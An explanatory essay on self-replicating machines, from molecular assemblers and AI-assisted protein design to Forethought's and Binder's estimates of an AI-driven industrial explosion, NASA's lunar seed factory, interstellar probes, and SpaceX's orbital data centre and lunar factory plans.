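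Human brains show that molecular machinery can build something intelligent, but a brain contains about 86 billion neurons, and no single cell can think like a person. Drexler's figures suggest how small an intelligent machine might be. Each of his mechanical logic gates would take up 10^−26 cubic metres, so a cube the size of the minimal assembler could hold at most 100,000, far too few for a language model. A small model with 400 million parameters, stored at four bits each, needs 1.6 billion bits. If each bit took up as much room as a gate, the memory would fit in a cube about 2.5 micrometres wide, the size of a large bacterium. An intelligent machine as small as a cell may therefore be possible if these unbuilt designs work, but the minimal assembler would be too small to be intelligent.

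### Will AI shorten the path?

The strongest evidence that AI will help comes from the soft route. Drexler's 1981 plan depended on designing proteins, which hardly anyone could do at the time. AI has made this much easier, and David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins and predicting their shapes. In 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. These viruses are replicators, although they rely on the bacteria to build their copies.

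AI can also operate laboratory equipment. In 2020 Philipp Leinen and colleagues described a program that learned by trial and error to lift single molecules off a silver surface with a microscope tip. A program that could run many such microscopes day and night would remove some of the tedium that has held back the hard route.

The Foresight Institute expects AI and nanotechnology to speed each other up. AI would design products for nanofactories thousands of times faster than human engineers, and nanofactories would make better and cheaper computers for AI. But nanofactories can only help once they exist, so this feedback is little reason to expect the first one soon.

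The argument for a slower path is that there are too few experiments. The AI systems that predict protein shapes learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had measured over several decades. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable dataset, and Rintamaki counts only a handful of relevant published experiments. Computers can calculate small reactions directly from quantum mechanics, and AI has made these calculations much faster, but researchers must still test whether the reactions happen as predicted and how often they fail.

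Long before today's AI, people in the field disagreed about why progress was slow. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that doubts about feasibility and the lack of an agreed plan were holding it back. He and Phoenix thought a well-funded effort might succeed within a decade. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, mainly blamed the difficulty of the science. AI that produced convincing designs could speed up progress a great deal if Drexler is right, but if Jones is right, AI will help mostly by making experiments cheaper and better chosen. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field. That is very little by the AI industry's standards, so money need not be the obstacle.

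AI will probably lead to new protein machines and modified cells well before it leads to dry assemblers, because the biological data already exist and every living cell is a working example. A measured error rate over thousands of consecutive operations would be better evidence of whether dry assemblers can work than another design.

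## Robot factories that build robot factories

Ordinary industry is much closer to copying itself than a molecular assembler is. As a whole, it already makes the machines it uses, but it needs hundreds of millions of people to run it. If AI and robots took over all of those people's work, industry could copy itself without human help.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from a non-profit that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes sets of factories whose machines make parts for one another and can together reproduce the whole set, so no single robot would have to build another by itself. An "industrial explosion" is the rapid growth that might follow. Forethought and the researcher Damon Binder each estimate an initial doubling time of about a year.

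### Robots that build robots today

Since 2001 the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has run a factory where robots assemble other robots, unattended for up to 30 days at a time. The factory's closure is low because its metal, chips and bearings come from elsewhere.

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate the number doubles every eight years, though Forethought estimates that the most recent doubling took six. Most of these robots are arms that repeat programmed movements. Humanoid robots, which could in principle replace a person on a production line, are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 in 2025.

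AI has made robots more adaptable. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that they can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost.) But when Binder wrote in August 2026, the factories and machines for fully automated production did not yet exist, and people still built and bought the robots.

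### From AI managers to robot factories

Forethought expects AI to begin by directing human workers, since this needs little new machinery. Cameras and microphones would let an AI follow each worker's actions and give advice in real time. Forethought guesses that workers would become twice as productive, that better organisation would triple output, and that office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would double the number of manual workers. Together these changes would raise output 12-fold, which Forethought rounds to 10. The first two probably overlap, because productive workers are part of what makes a firm well run, and the whole increase could happen only once.

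Robots would then gradually take over physical work. Once they could do all of it, including making more robots, growth would no longer depend on the number of human workers. In the final stage, if such nanotechnology is possible at all, the machines would shrink towards the molecular scale, because small things are quicker to build.

Forethought thinks all this would start later than rapid progress in software and go more slowly. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, whereas building millions of robots would take years.

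### Two estimates of a one-year doubling time

Forethought asked how quickly robots could double in number with today's machinery, if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. One method compares the value of factories with what they produce:

payback time = value of buildings and equipment / value added per year

Value added is the value of a firm's output minus the materials and services it buys. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year, all in the form of new factory equipment, could replace itself in a year. (A summary table in the note prints the ratio upside down, but the calculation has it the right way up.)

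Forethought's figures for American manufacturing in 2022, $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of capital, should both be in trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2024), which contains official statistics, gives the value added as $2.68 trillion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes government data, shows that the construction industry alone held $458 billion of capital, so manufacturing cannot have held only $5.4 billion. Both figures are off by the same factor, so their ratio still gives a payback time of about two years.

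Forethought treats the two-year payback time as the doubling time. If new equipment immediately began producing more equipment, the doubling time would be about 0.69 times the payback time, or 17 months. Forethought then reduces its two-year estimate to one year or less, mainly because it expects AI to run factories two to four times as productively.

The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, as skilfully as the best workers, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

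Forethought considers this too fast. The $100,000 includes only a small charge for the use of a factory, since owners spread a factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every two years, new factories would have to pay for themselves in two years, and the charge would be five times as high. Even if the whole $100,000 were factory charges, the robot would then cost $500,000, and it would earn $480,000 in two years. This problem alone could therefore lengthen the doubling time to about two years at most. Forethought settles on one to two years, then halves that because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

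Both methods give a doubling time of one year only after adjustments of a factor of two or more, so their agreement is weak evidence for that figure. Neither fully accounts for the mines, power stations and railways that would also have to double.

### From a year to weeks

By Wright's law, robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them, and robots that cost half as much to make would multiply twice as fast. Based on learning curves in other industries, Forethought expects the robot population to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

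Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the figure for the economy as a whole, and the first doubling takes a year. The robots would then double every year for three years, every six months for the next 18 months, and every three months for the nine months after that. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots, and the doubling time would be down to six and a half weeks. This growth is hyperbolic, so something would have to stop it.

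Forethought uses animal reproduction to estimate how fast robot factories could double in number at most. Rats in good conditions can double in about six weeks. Fruit flies are faster, because an egg becomes an adult in a week and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If none died, one pair could become 202 flies in eight days, doubling about every 29 hours. Some bacteria double even faster, but Forethought excludes them because it thinks they are probably too simple to build complex machines. It considers rats a more cautious guide than flies, which are weak and can't follow instructions.

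The flies show that something with a brain, legs and wings can grow in about a week. But rats and flies, like most bacteria, live on food that other organisms have made, while a robot factory would have to start with rock. Animals also contain no steel beams or copper windings. These differences make them better evidence about how fast assembly could be than about mining and smelting. Forethought roughly calculates that robots could reach a doubling time of under a day before filling the Earth, but this extends its learning curves well beyond any data.

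### The von Neumann growth rate

A better estimate has to follow the supply chain. Economists do this with input–output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The tables record what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

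An economy with only one industry shows how the calculation works. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of materials, takes d dollars to replace worn-out equipment and requires k dollars of equipment in place. If everything left over becomes new equipment, the economy grows at the rate

g = (1 − a − d)/k

With the illustrative values a = 0.5, d = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the growth rate is 0.8 per year and output doubles in about ten months.

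A real economy has hundreds of industries, and extra steel is no use without cranes to lift it. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries can grow together, each supplying what the others need, with nothing set aside for consumption. Von Neumann showed how to calculate this rate in 1937, eleven years before his lecture on self-reproducing machines.

Binder, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculated this rate in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used American tables for 2017 with about 400 industries and assumed that computers and $30,000 robots replace all human labour, while production methods otherwise stay the same. The table shows his growth rates as doubling times in months, and each row includes the effects of the rows above it.

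| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Round-the-clock shifts | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| The cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consuming part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. Tables for other rich countries gave him similar results.

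The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy can grow. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night, replacing people earning $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. But the economy would still need about a year to double, because it mostly has to build things other than robots. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, construction and machinery make up 37% of output, compared with 6% today, while robots and data centres together make up 2%.

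No country has that mix now, so growth would start more slowly. Binder modelled the transition and found that electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

The figures in the table also include a lot of equipment that only human workers need, such as offices. Without it, Binder's maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, enough to double the economy in about seven months, before counting delays. That economy still runs largely on fossil fuels. If it ran only on electricity from solar plants like today's, the maximum would fall to 0.48 a year, and the economy would double in about 17 months.

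### Short-lived machines and old methods

Present methods of production suit an economy with expensive workers and slow growth. Binder looks at alternatives in the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Companies now buy machines that last for decades. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold during the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so cheap machines that wear out quickly would make more sense.

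Some old methods would also become attractive again if robots made labour cheap. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per tonne of steel. Binder calculates that the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. He let a model choose among methods from five different years and combined this with other savings, such as bringing average factories closer to the standard of the best. His central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He calls these effects a "grab bag", and each is uncertain.

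Delays matter more as growth speeds up. If an economy would grow at a rate g₀ without delays, and new equipment takes τ years to start work, the actual rate g satisfies

g = g₀e^(−gτ)

With g₀ = 2 and a construction delay of half a year, the growth rate g is only 1.13, so the doubling time lengthens from four months to seven. Making the equipment twice as productive would raise g₀ to 4 but g only to 1.7. Beyond a certain point, building faster increases growth more than making the equipment more productive.

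One reader estimated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks, mostly by making everything five times smaller. Many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale, but the reader noted that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. The small machines would also have to build larger ones before they could produce anything full-sized.

### Solar power that pays back its energy in days

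Solar power slows Binder's economy because today's solar plants take so long to replace the energy that went into them. Suppose that a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so that its energy payback time is ten days. If solar power were the only energy source and all of it went into making panels, the number of panels could grow by at most a tenth a day:

maximum growth rate = 1 / payback time

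At best, the number of panels would double in about seven days. No economy that relied on them could keep growing faster than that, even if everything else were free.

The same rule applies to every industry whose products are used to make more of those products. Binder estimates that solar electricity has a payback time of 19 months with present methods, counting all the industries that supply it. The payback time is about a month for machine tools and less than three weeks for iron and steel.

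He then worked out how quickly solar power could reproduce if engineers designed it for that purpose. Today's panels have to survive about 25 years outdoors. His design is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which machines would unroll over the ground, staple down and replace after a year. Its two light-absorbing layers are perovskites, crystals that can capture most of the light they respond to in a layer half a micrometre thick. A square metre of film takes 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so it takes little more than a day to generate the energy used to make the film alone.

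The electricity also has to reach the factories and last through the night. For a system that sends power 1,000 kilometres and includes batteries, Binder estimates the energy cost of each watt of average output:

| Part | Megajoules per watt |
|---|---|
| Solar film | 0.15 |
| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 |
| Iron-air batteries | 0.17 |
| Total, before rounding | 0.90 |

A watt is one joule a second, so the system needs about 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days, to pay back its energy.

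The factories that make these parts take energy to build too. In a slowly growing economy, each factory spreads that cost over decades of output. If industry grows at a rate g, however, the average piece of equipment is only 1/g old, and the output so far has to cover the whole cost. With time in days, Binder's estimates for 36 industrial processes give

payback time = 10.4 + 154g

The maximum growth rate is 1 divided by this payback time, which means that

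154g² + 10.4g = 1

and g is about 0.054 a day. Solar power could then double every 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and to build and heat up the factories lengthens this to 16 days. Transport between sites would add more, but Binder still gets a month or less if every step in the supply chain involves 12 days of waiting. With factories as heavily equipped as today's, the doubling time would be about a month before any of these delays.

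This is an upper limit on how fast one industry could grow, not a forecast for the economy. The calculation assumes that robots, chips and complicated machinery arrive as fast as the solar industry needs them, and Binder thinks these could limit growth more than energy does. The design also has not been built. Its batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have shown it working for only hundreds of hours.

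Growth at this pace couldn't last long either. If the new system already supplied 18 terawatts, roughly the world's present energy use, and doubled every 16 days, it would reach 100 terawatts in less than six weeks. By then it would have used up the known reserves of caesium and iodine. A different design might avoid caesium, though, and factories could extract iodine from seawater. In about four and a half months, solar film would cover all the land on Earth.

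### What could slow it down

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, because making them is very complex and new equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could spend much more on them and expand the chip industry early. But he had not studied chip making in detail, and he accepted that his tables might not show a bottleneck within a broader industry.

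That is a serious gap, because tables in dollars can show that chip-making tools cost little compared with buildings and heavy machinery, but not that anyone could make twice as many next year. Another reader thought the difficulty might apply only to the most advanced chips, and that production of older types could expand quickly. If so, it matters how well robots could work with older chips.

Some tasks may be impossible to automate. Binder replies that people freed from other work could do them. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. Reassigning people works for tasks that most of them can learn, but it would help much less if the remaining task were repairing the world's most complicated machines.

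Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would reduce growth by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. All mining makes up about 1% of output, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. The copper ore mined in 1900 contained about 2% copper, and today's contains about 0.5%. In an economy ten times larger, Binder expects 0.15%, which would more than triple the mining equipment needed per tonne of metal. Below roughly 0.1%, most of the copper is bound within ordinary rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

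Oil would run short much sooner. Building enough equipment for an economy four times larger would largely exhaust the reserves, which is one reason Binder studied solar power. His model of a solar economy, in the first part of the series, included only four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this was far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

Another reader asked who would buy everything, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for three or four doublings. After that, growth would have to serve some other purpose, and readers suggested arms races and projects to remake the world to fit an ideology. The reader who raised the objection found these possible but much more specific than a general prediction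 of endless growth. The same question applies to Moravec's and Schmidhuber's forecasts of machines spreading through the solar system, because somebody, or the machines themselves, would have to want the expansion.

Governments could also refuse permits. Binder's fastest estimates leave out the time companies now spend waiting for official approval, but Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a summary of an interview with him, gives a doubling time of roughly a year even with heavy regulation. He argues that bans would be unstable, because a state that allowed the robots would soon be much richer and better armed than its neighbours. That is a strong reason to doubt that every country would hold back forever, but growth could still start late, because only a few countries make advanced chips and their governments could delay exports.

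### Whether it will happen

The calculations assume that machines do all the work production requires, which nobody has yet achieved. Economic theory supports Binder's view of what would follow. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even if machines did no research. Binder acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but says they are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen.

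A forum user who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. That seems fair. Input–output tables don't show when robots will be able to repair a blast furnace, and Binder doesn't claim to know whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He thinks current AI systems are far from it, and his own attempts to automate his job have failed.

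## Self-growing industry on the Moon and in orbit

An automated economy on Earth could grow out of existing mines, factories and power stations, but industry on the Moon would have to start with whatever rockets could land there. NASA studied how to do this in 1980, and in 2026 the rocket company SpaceX told investors that it would build robotic satellite factories there.

### NASA's lunar factory

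The NASA design came out of a ten-week summer project at the University of Santa Clara in California. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, describe a "seed" factory of 100 tonnes that would land on the Moon, take about a year to unpack, and then make 100 tonnes of its own machinery every working year. Production would have four steps:

1. Mining robots dig lunar soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory.
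2. Chemical plants separate the minerals and use hydrofluoric acid to extract the elements.
3. Casting machines and lasers turn basalt, iron, aluminium and magnesium into parts.
4. Other robots assemble the parts into machines, which either enlarge the factory or start a new one elsewhere.

The factory would stand on slabs of melted soil under a canopy of solar cells, and would at first be 120 metres across.

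The team chose the 100 tonnes and the one-year copying time as starting values rather than deriving them, then checked whether plausible machinery would fit. It chose 100 tonnes partly because a former head of NASA had already been using that figure in public.

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15–76 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20 |
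| Paving robots | 12 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6–7 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The machinery fits, but the estimates for parts fabrication, the equipment that has to make everything else, differ by a factor of about 150. Freitas and Gilbreath call their figures crude and the design a proof of principle. Computing has since become much less of a problem. They estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a phone.

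They also write that output could reach about a million tonnes a year in just ten years. These are working years, and each takes two calendar years in their table, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar nights. Even then, ordinary doubling gives only 512 factories and 51,200 tonnes a year. The higher figure assumes that all the existing factories cooperate on each new one. If N factories can build the next in 1/N of a year, then reaching N factories takes

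1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years.

The number of factories then grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year instead of 2, and reaches 12,367 after ten working years. Payback time and doubling time differ in the same way in the estimates for robot factories on Earth. This faster growth requires the factories to divide every job perfectly, however far apart they are.

Crowding would be another problem. A factory surrounded by its own copies would have no fresh soil to dig, so growth would happen only at the edge of the field and would no longer be exponential. The team thought the factories could avoid this by moving materials through the field. About three billion factories would cover the Moon.

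### The missing few per cent

The team's most careful calculation was about chemical elements. For each element, it worked out how much soil the factory would have to process to make a kilogram of itself:

soil needed = share of the element in the factory / (share in the soil × share recovered)

Lunar soil is 6.8% aluminium but only 14 parts per million copper. A factory that was 10% aluminium and recovered 93% of the aluminium it dug up would need 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, while one that was just 1% copper would need about 750 kilograms. The design therefore uses aluminium wire, with spun basalt as insulation. Plastics would be difficult too, since the soil contains only about 100 parts per million of carbon.

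The scarcest element sets the total, so a factory that uses fewer elements needs much less soil:

| Materials in the factory | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The mix used by American industry | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| The average non-fuel materials that people use | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| The team's own design | 18 | 45 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil are enough for more than 90% closure. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5–10% from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

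These percentages describe elements, not finished parts, so a factory with plenty of silicon may still be unable to make a chip. To prove that the factory could make all its own parts, the team would have needed a list of every one, down to the screws. The team argued only that this was plausible. The 90–96% closure that Freitas and Gilbreath quote from earlier studies is for space factories that would make other products but not copy themselves.

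The share of each factory that must come from Earth matters more as the factories multiply. This table shows how many tonnes Earth would have to send in one working year so that every factory could copy itself once.

| Working years | Factories | 10% missing | 4% missing | 1% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 160 | 64 | 16 |
| 10 | 512 | 5,120 | 2,048 | 512 |
| 15 | 16,384 | 163,840 | 65,536 | 16,384 |
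| 20 | 524,288 | 5.2 million | 2.1 million | 524,288 |

Cutting the imported share from 10% to 1% would be a major engineering achievement, but it would delay the point at which imports reach any given level by only 3.3 doublings of the industry, or six to seven years.

### A starship and a smaller seed

A replicator that travels to another star cannot rely on imports. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980) estimated that such a machine would need about 1,000 years per generation, given a roughly tenfold improvement in space manufacturing. In a later paper, *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, the probe lands on a rocky moon of a Jupiter-like planet and works there for 500 years. According to Centauri Dreams, each new probe would also take 500 years, and the seed factory would make up half the payload.

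Freitas and Gilbreath put the seed's mass at 433 tonnes, only about four times that of the lunar seed. It would take hundreds of times longer to replicate, because it would have to build an entire starship and mine the fuel. Freitas started from Daedalus, a British design for a starship of about 54,000 tonnes, more than 100 times the mass of his seed. At one doubling every 500 years, growing from one probe to a trillion would take about 20,000 years, even without travel time.

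In 2013, Philip Metzger and colleagues looked for the smallest useful way to start industry in space. Their plan, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, would land as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years. The first machines could make only part of what they needed, and each generation would make a larger share of the next. People on Earth would operate the robots at first, which is practical because a signal takes under three seconds to reach the Moon and return. In the asteroid belt the delay is tens of minutes, so the machines would have to become autonomous before spreading there.

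Imports stay small because closure rises before most of the growth takes place. Metzger and colleagues expected a final equipment mass of between 156 and 40,000 tonnes, depending on their assumptions. In the low case, imports make up about 8% of that mass, which fits with Earth supplying the difficult parts. The high case assumes faster manufacturing and a total of 41 tonnes launched to the Moon, and imports make up only about 0.1%. In that case, the lunar factories would have to make almost everything themselves, including nearly all the electronics for as many as 100,000 humanoid robots.

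### Ellery's printed machines

Alex Ellery of Carleton University in Canada is trying to build machines without any imported electronics, using components simple enough for a small factory to print from lunar or asteroid material. His group has 3D-printed parts of an electric motor from plastic filled with iron powder. In *Self replicating probes in SETI*, he reports that he has also identified a way to print neural-network circuits. He argues that a machine with motors to move things and circuits to control them could build nearly anything, including itself, and he calls self-replication technology "imminent".

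Simple components are a sensible answer to the closure problem, because they need fewer elements and less precise tools. Ellery also favors simple components in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, where he points to mirrors that heat a thermionic converter (a device whose hot surface gives off electrons) as an alternative to solar cells, and suggests that builders could make a simple type of nuclear reactor from lunar resources. He also thinks language models are poorly suited to controlling machines in the physical world, and prefers to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

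Simplicity reduces performance. Suppose that each printed connection in a neural network took up a cubic millimetre. A small language model with 400 million parameters would then fill 0.4 cubic metres, which is bulky but not absurd. But a printer that made one connection a second would need almost 13 years. A mining robot may need a far smaller network, and many printers could work at once, so the idea remains possible, but "imminent" seems premature. Ellery has evidence for some of the components, but no machine has yet used them to make another set, and plastic is a poor substitute for lunar material.

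### SpaceX's million satellites

SpaceX has much more money and launch capacity than any of these researchers, but its plans start with satellites made on Earth. They differ greatly in how far they have got:

| Plan | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A million computing satellites, called Starmind | Filed in January and conditionally approved in November |
| The first Starmind satellite | Design unveiled, not launched |
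| Starship, the rocket that would carry them | Funded and flying, still in tests |
| An electromagnetic launcher on the Moon | A stated intention in SpaceX's share prospectus |
| Robotic satellite factories on the Moon | Announced to investors, not built |
| Robots that form a von Neumann probe | A remark by Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive |

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American communications satellites. Its *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) describes SpaceX's request for up to a million satellites between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up, with exemptions from the usual deployment deadlines and from posting a bond. The satellites would link to one another by laser and run on sunlight.

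The FCC approved the plan on 25 November but set deadlines. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), SpaceX must have one satellite working by 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all of them by 2040. It must also file a final plan for avoiding debris before it puts any satellite above 600 kilometres. That condition would apply to every satellite in the representative layout in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed in March, which has 998,240 satellites, all above 680 kilometres.

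Meeting the last deadline would mean adding 250,000 satellites a year from 2038 to 2040. Wall (2026) points out in *Green light for Starmind* that all countries and companies have launched only about 28,000 since 1957. If Starmind satellites lasted five years, as he expects SpaceX's communications satellites to, replacing old ones would take 200,000 a year. Starship can carry 60 of the newest communications satellites at a time, so replacements alone would need about nine launches a day, and probably more because the computing satellites look larger.

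L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed the application. SpaceX replied that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space in those orbits. That is not very reassuring, because the collision risk depends on how often paths cross, and everything at these heights moves at more than seven kilometres a second. SpaceX has a better argument in its safety record, since it says it has only one dead satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation.

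Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham told Scientific American that even a tiny failure rate would be a large problem at this scale. If 1% of a million satellites failed before SpaceX could steer them down, 10,000 dead satellites would be left in orbit, nearly as many as the working ones SpaceX has today. At 1,000 kilometres, where the air is extremely thin, they could stay up for centuries.

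Only small tests have reached orbit so far. Google launched a craft in October with four AI processors and 1 kilowatt of solar power, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. SpaceX's first design, AI1, would have 120 kilowatts of computing equipment. SpaceX aims to launch the first Starmind satellite in the third quarter of 2027, although its prospectus gave 2028 as the earliest deployment date.

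### What computing in orbit would cost

In a February 2026 memo quoted by The Space Review, Musk wrote that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. But his company SpaceX warned investors that orbital computing and settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technology, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). Companies have to list such risks by law, and doing so protects them from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean SpaceX expects these projects to fail.

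People often assume that cooling is easy in space because space is cold. In fact a vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. The power that a surface radiates is

P = εσAT⁴

where A is its area, T its temperature in kelvins, ε a number close to 0.9 for a good radiator, and σ a constant, 5.67 × 10^−8. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* gives each satellite 110 square metres of double-sided radiator, or 220 square metres of surface if the figure counts one side. To get rid of 120 kilowatts, the surface would have to be at about 320 kelvins (48 °C), or slightly hotter allowing for warmth from the Earth. Chips can run at that temperature. Cooling therefore looks possible, although the US Government Accountability Office has named it as a significant challenge, and a leak in the pumped liquid could disable a whole satellite.

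Cost is harder to judge. A rough example shows what matters most. Suppose that AI servers cost $35,000 for each kilowatt they draw and last five years. On the ground, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and with 20% extra for cooling, their electricity would cost

5 × 8,760 × 1.2 × $0.08 ≈ $4,200.

Free sunlight would therefore save only about an eighth of the price of the servers. Out of that saving, the owner would have to pay for the launch:

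| Launch price per kilogram | Satellite weighs 10 kg per kilowatt | Satellite weighs 20 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500, about the price on a full Falcon Heavy | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| $200 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| $100 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

At $200 a kilogram, the electricity saving roughly pays for the launch. Google's engineers reached a similar conclusion in 2025 and thought launch prices might fall that far by the mid-2030s, several years after Musk's date. Google has its own orbital project, so it has no obvious reason to be pessimistic. Comparing only launch and electricity costs leaves out the satellite's panels, radiators and frame, as well as the ground data centre's building, chillers and grid connection.

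Repairs could matter as much as launch prices. On the ground, a technician can replace a faulty cable or board. If 5% of the servers in orbit failed each year for lack of such repairs, the owner would lose about 11.5% of their output over five years. On $35,000 of servers, that is a loss of about $4,000, nearly as much as free electricity would save.

SpaceX's case for computing in orbit is stronger on speed than on cost. Companies building data centres on Earth have to wait for power stations, grid connections and permits, and often face local opposition. Servers that last five years lose about $7,000 of value per kilowatt for each year they stand idle, more than their electricity would cost over their whole life. If power on the ground became scarce enough, companies might pay extra to compute in orbit. But Starship would have to become cheap first, and it is not yet fully reusable in practice.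 On a recent flight, SpaceX caught the upper stage at the launch pad but lost the booster in an explosion.

### Factories on the Moon

SpaceX's plans include the Moon because rockets from Earth cannot carry enough. In his February memo, quoted by Universe Today, Musk imagined a Starship taking off every hour with 200 tonnes on board, or about 1.75 million tonnes a year. For anything larger, he wants factories on the Moon and a mass driver, a track that accelerates payloads with electromagnets. Launching from the Moon is physically easier because escaping it takes about a twentieth of the energy per kilogram that escaping the Earth does, and there is no air in the way.

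Official documents mention the mass driver but contain few commitments. SpaceX's share prospectus, the *S-1/A*, defines it as a system the company "intend[s] to build". According to Space Connect, the FCC application also mentions lunar manufacturing as something that could follow over time. The approval covers only satellites around the Earth.

Musk went further in a call with investors in the summer of 2026, promising factories staffed largely by robots "faster than you think", according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. SpaceX had just reported quarterly losses of $542 million on its space business and $1.257 billion on AI, mostly offset by profits from its communications satellites. Patrick Suermann, a construction science professor at Texas A&M University, told the magazine that the plan made economic sense because fuel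 is the most expensive part of a launch. That is wrong for today's rockets, whose fuel costs far less than the hardware that is discarded or refurbished after each flight. It could become true of a fully reusable Starship, but launches from Earth would then also be cheap, which would weaken the case for moving the factory.

According to Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon*, Musk claims in a memo that lunar factories could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space every year and so capture a "non-trivial percentage" of the Sun's power. Even the lower figure is nearly 30 times the world's present energy use. At about a kilowatt per processor, 500 terawatts would take 500 billion processors a year, or roughly 60 for every person on Earth. Musk hopes that Starship will eventually carry 10 million tonnes a year. If that were all processors, each could weigh only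 20 grams, enough for the bare silicon but not for its circuit board and cooling. Lunar factories would have to make nearly everything else, and chip production would have to grow enormously.

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. At a steady 1,000 terawatts of new capacity a year, it would take almost four billion years to capture 1% of that. Reaching 1% within a human lifetime would require factories that copy themselves, and SpaceX's published plans are much vaguer about those than about satellites.

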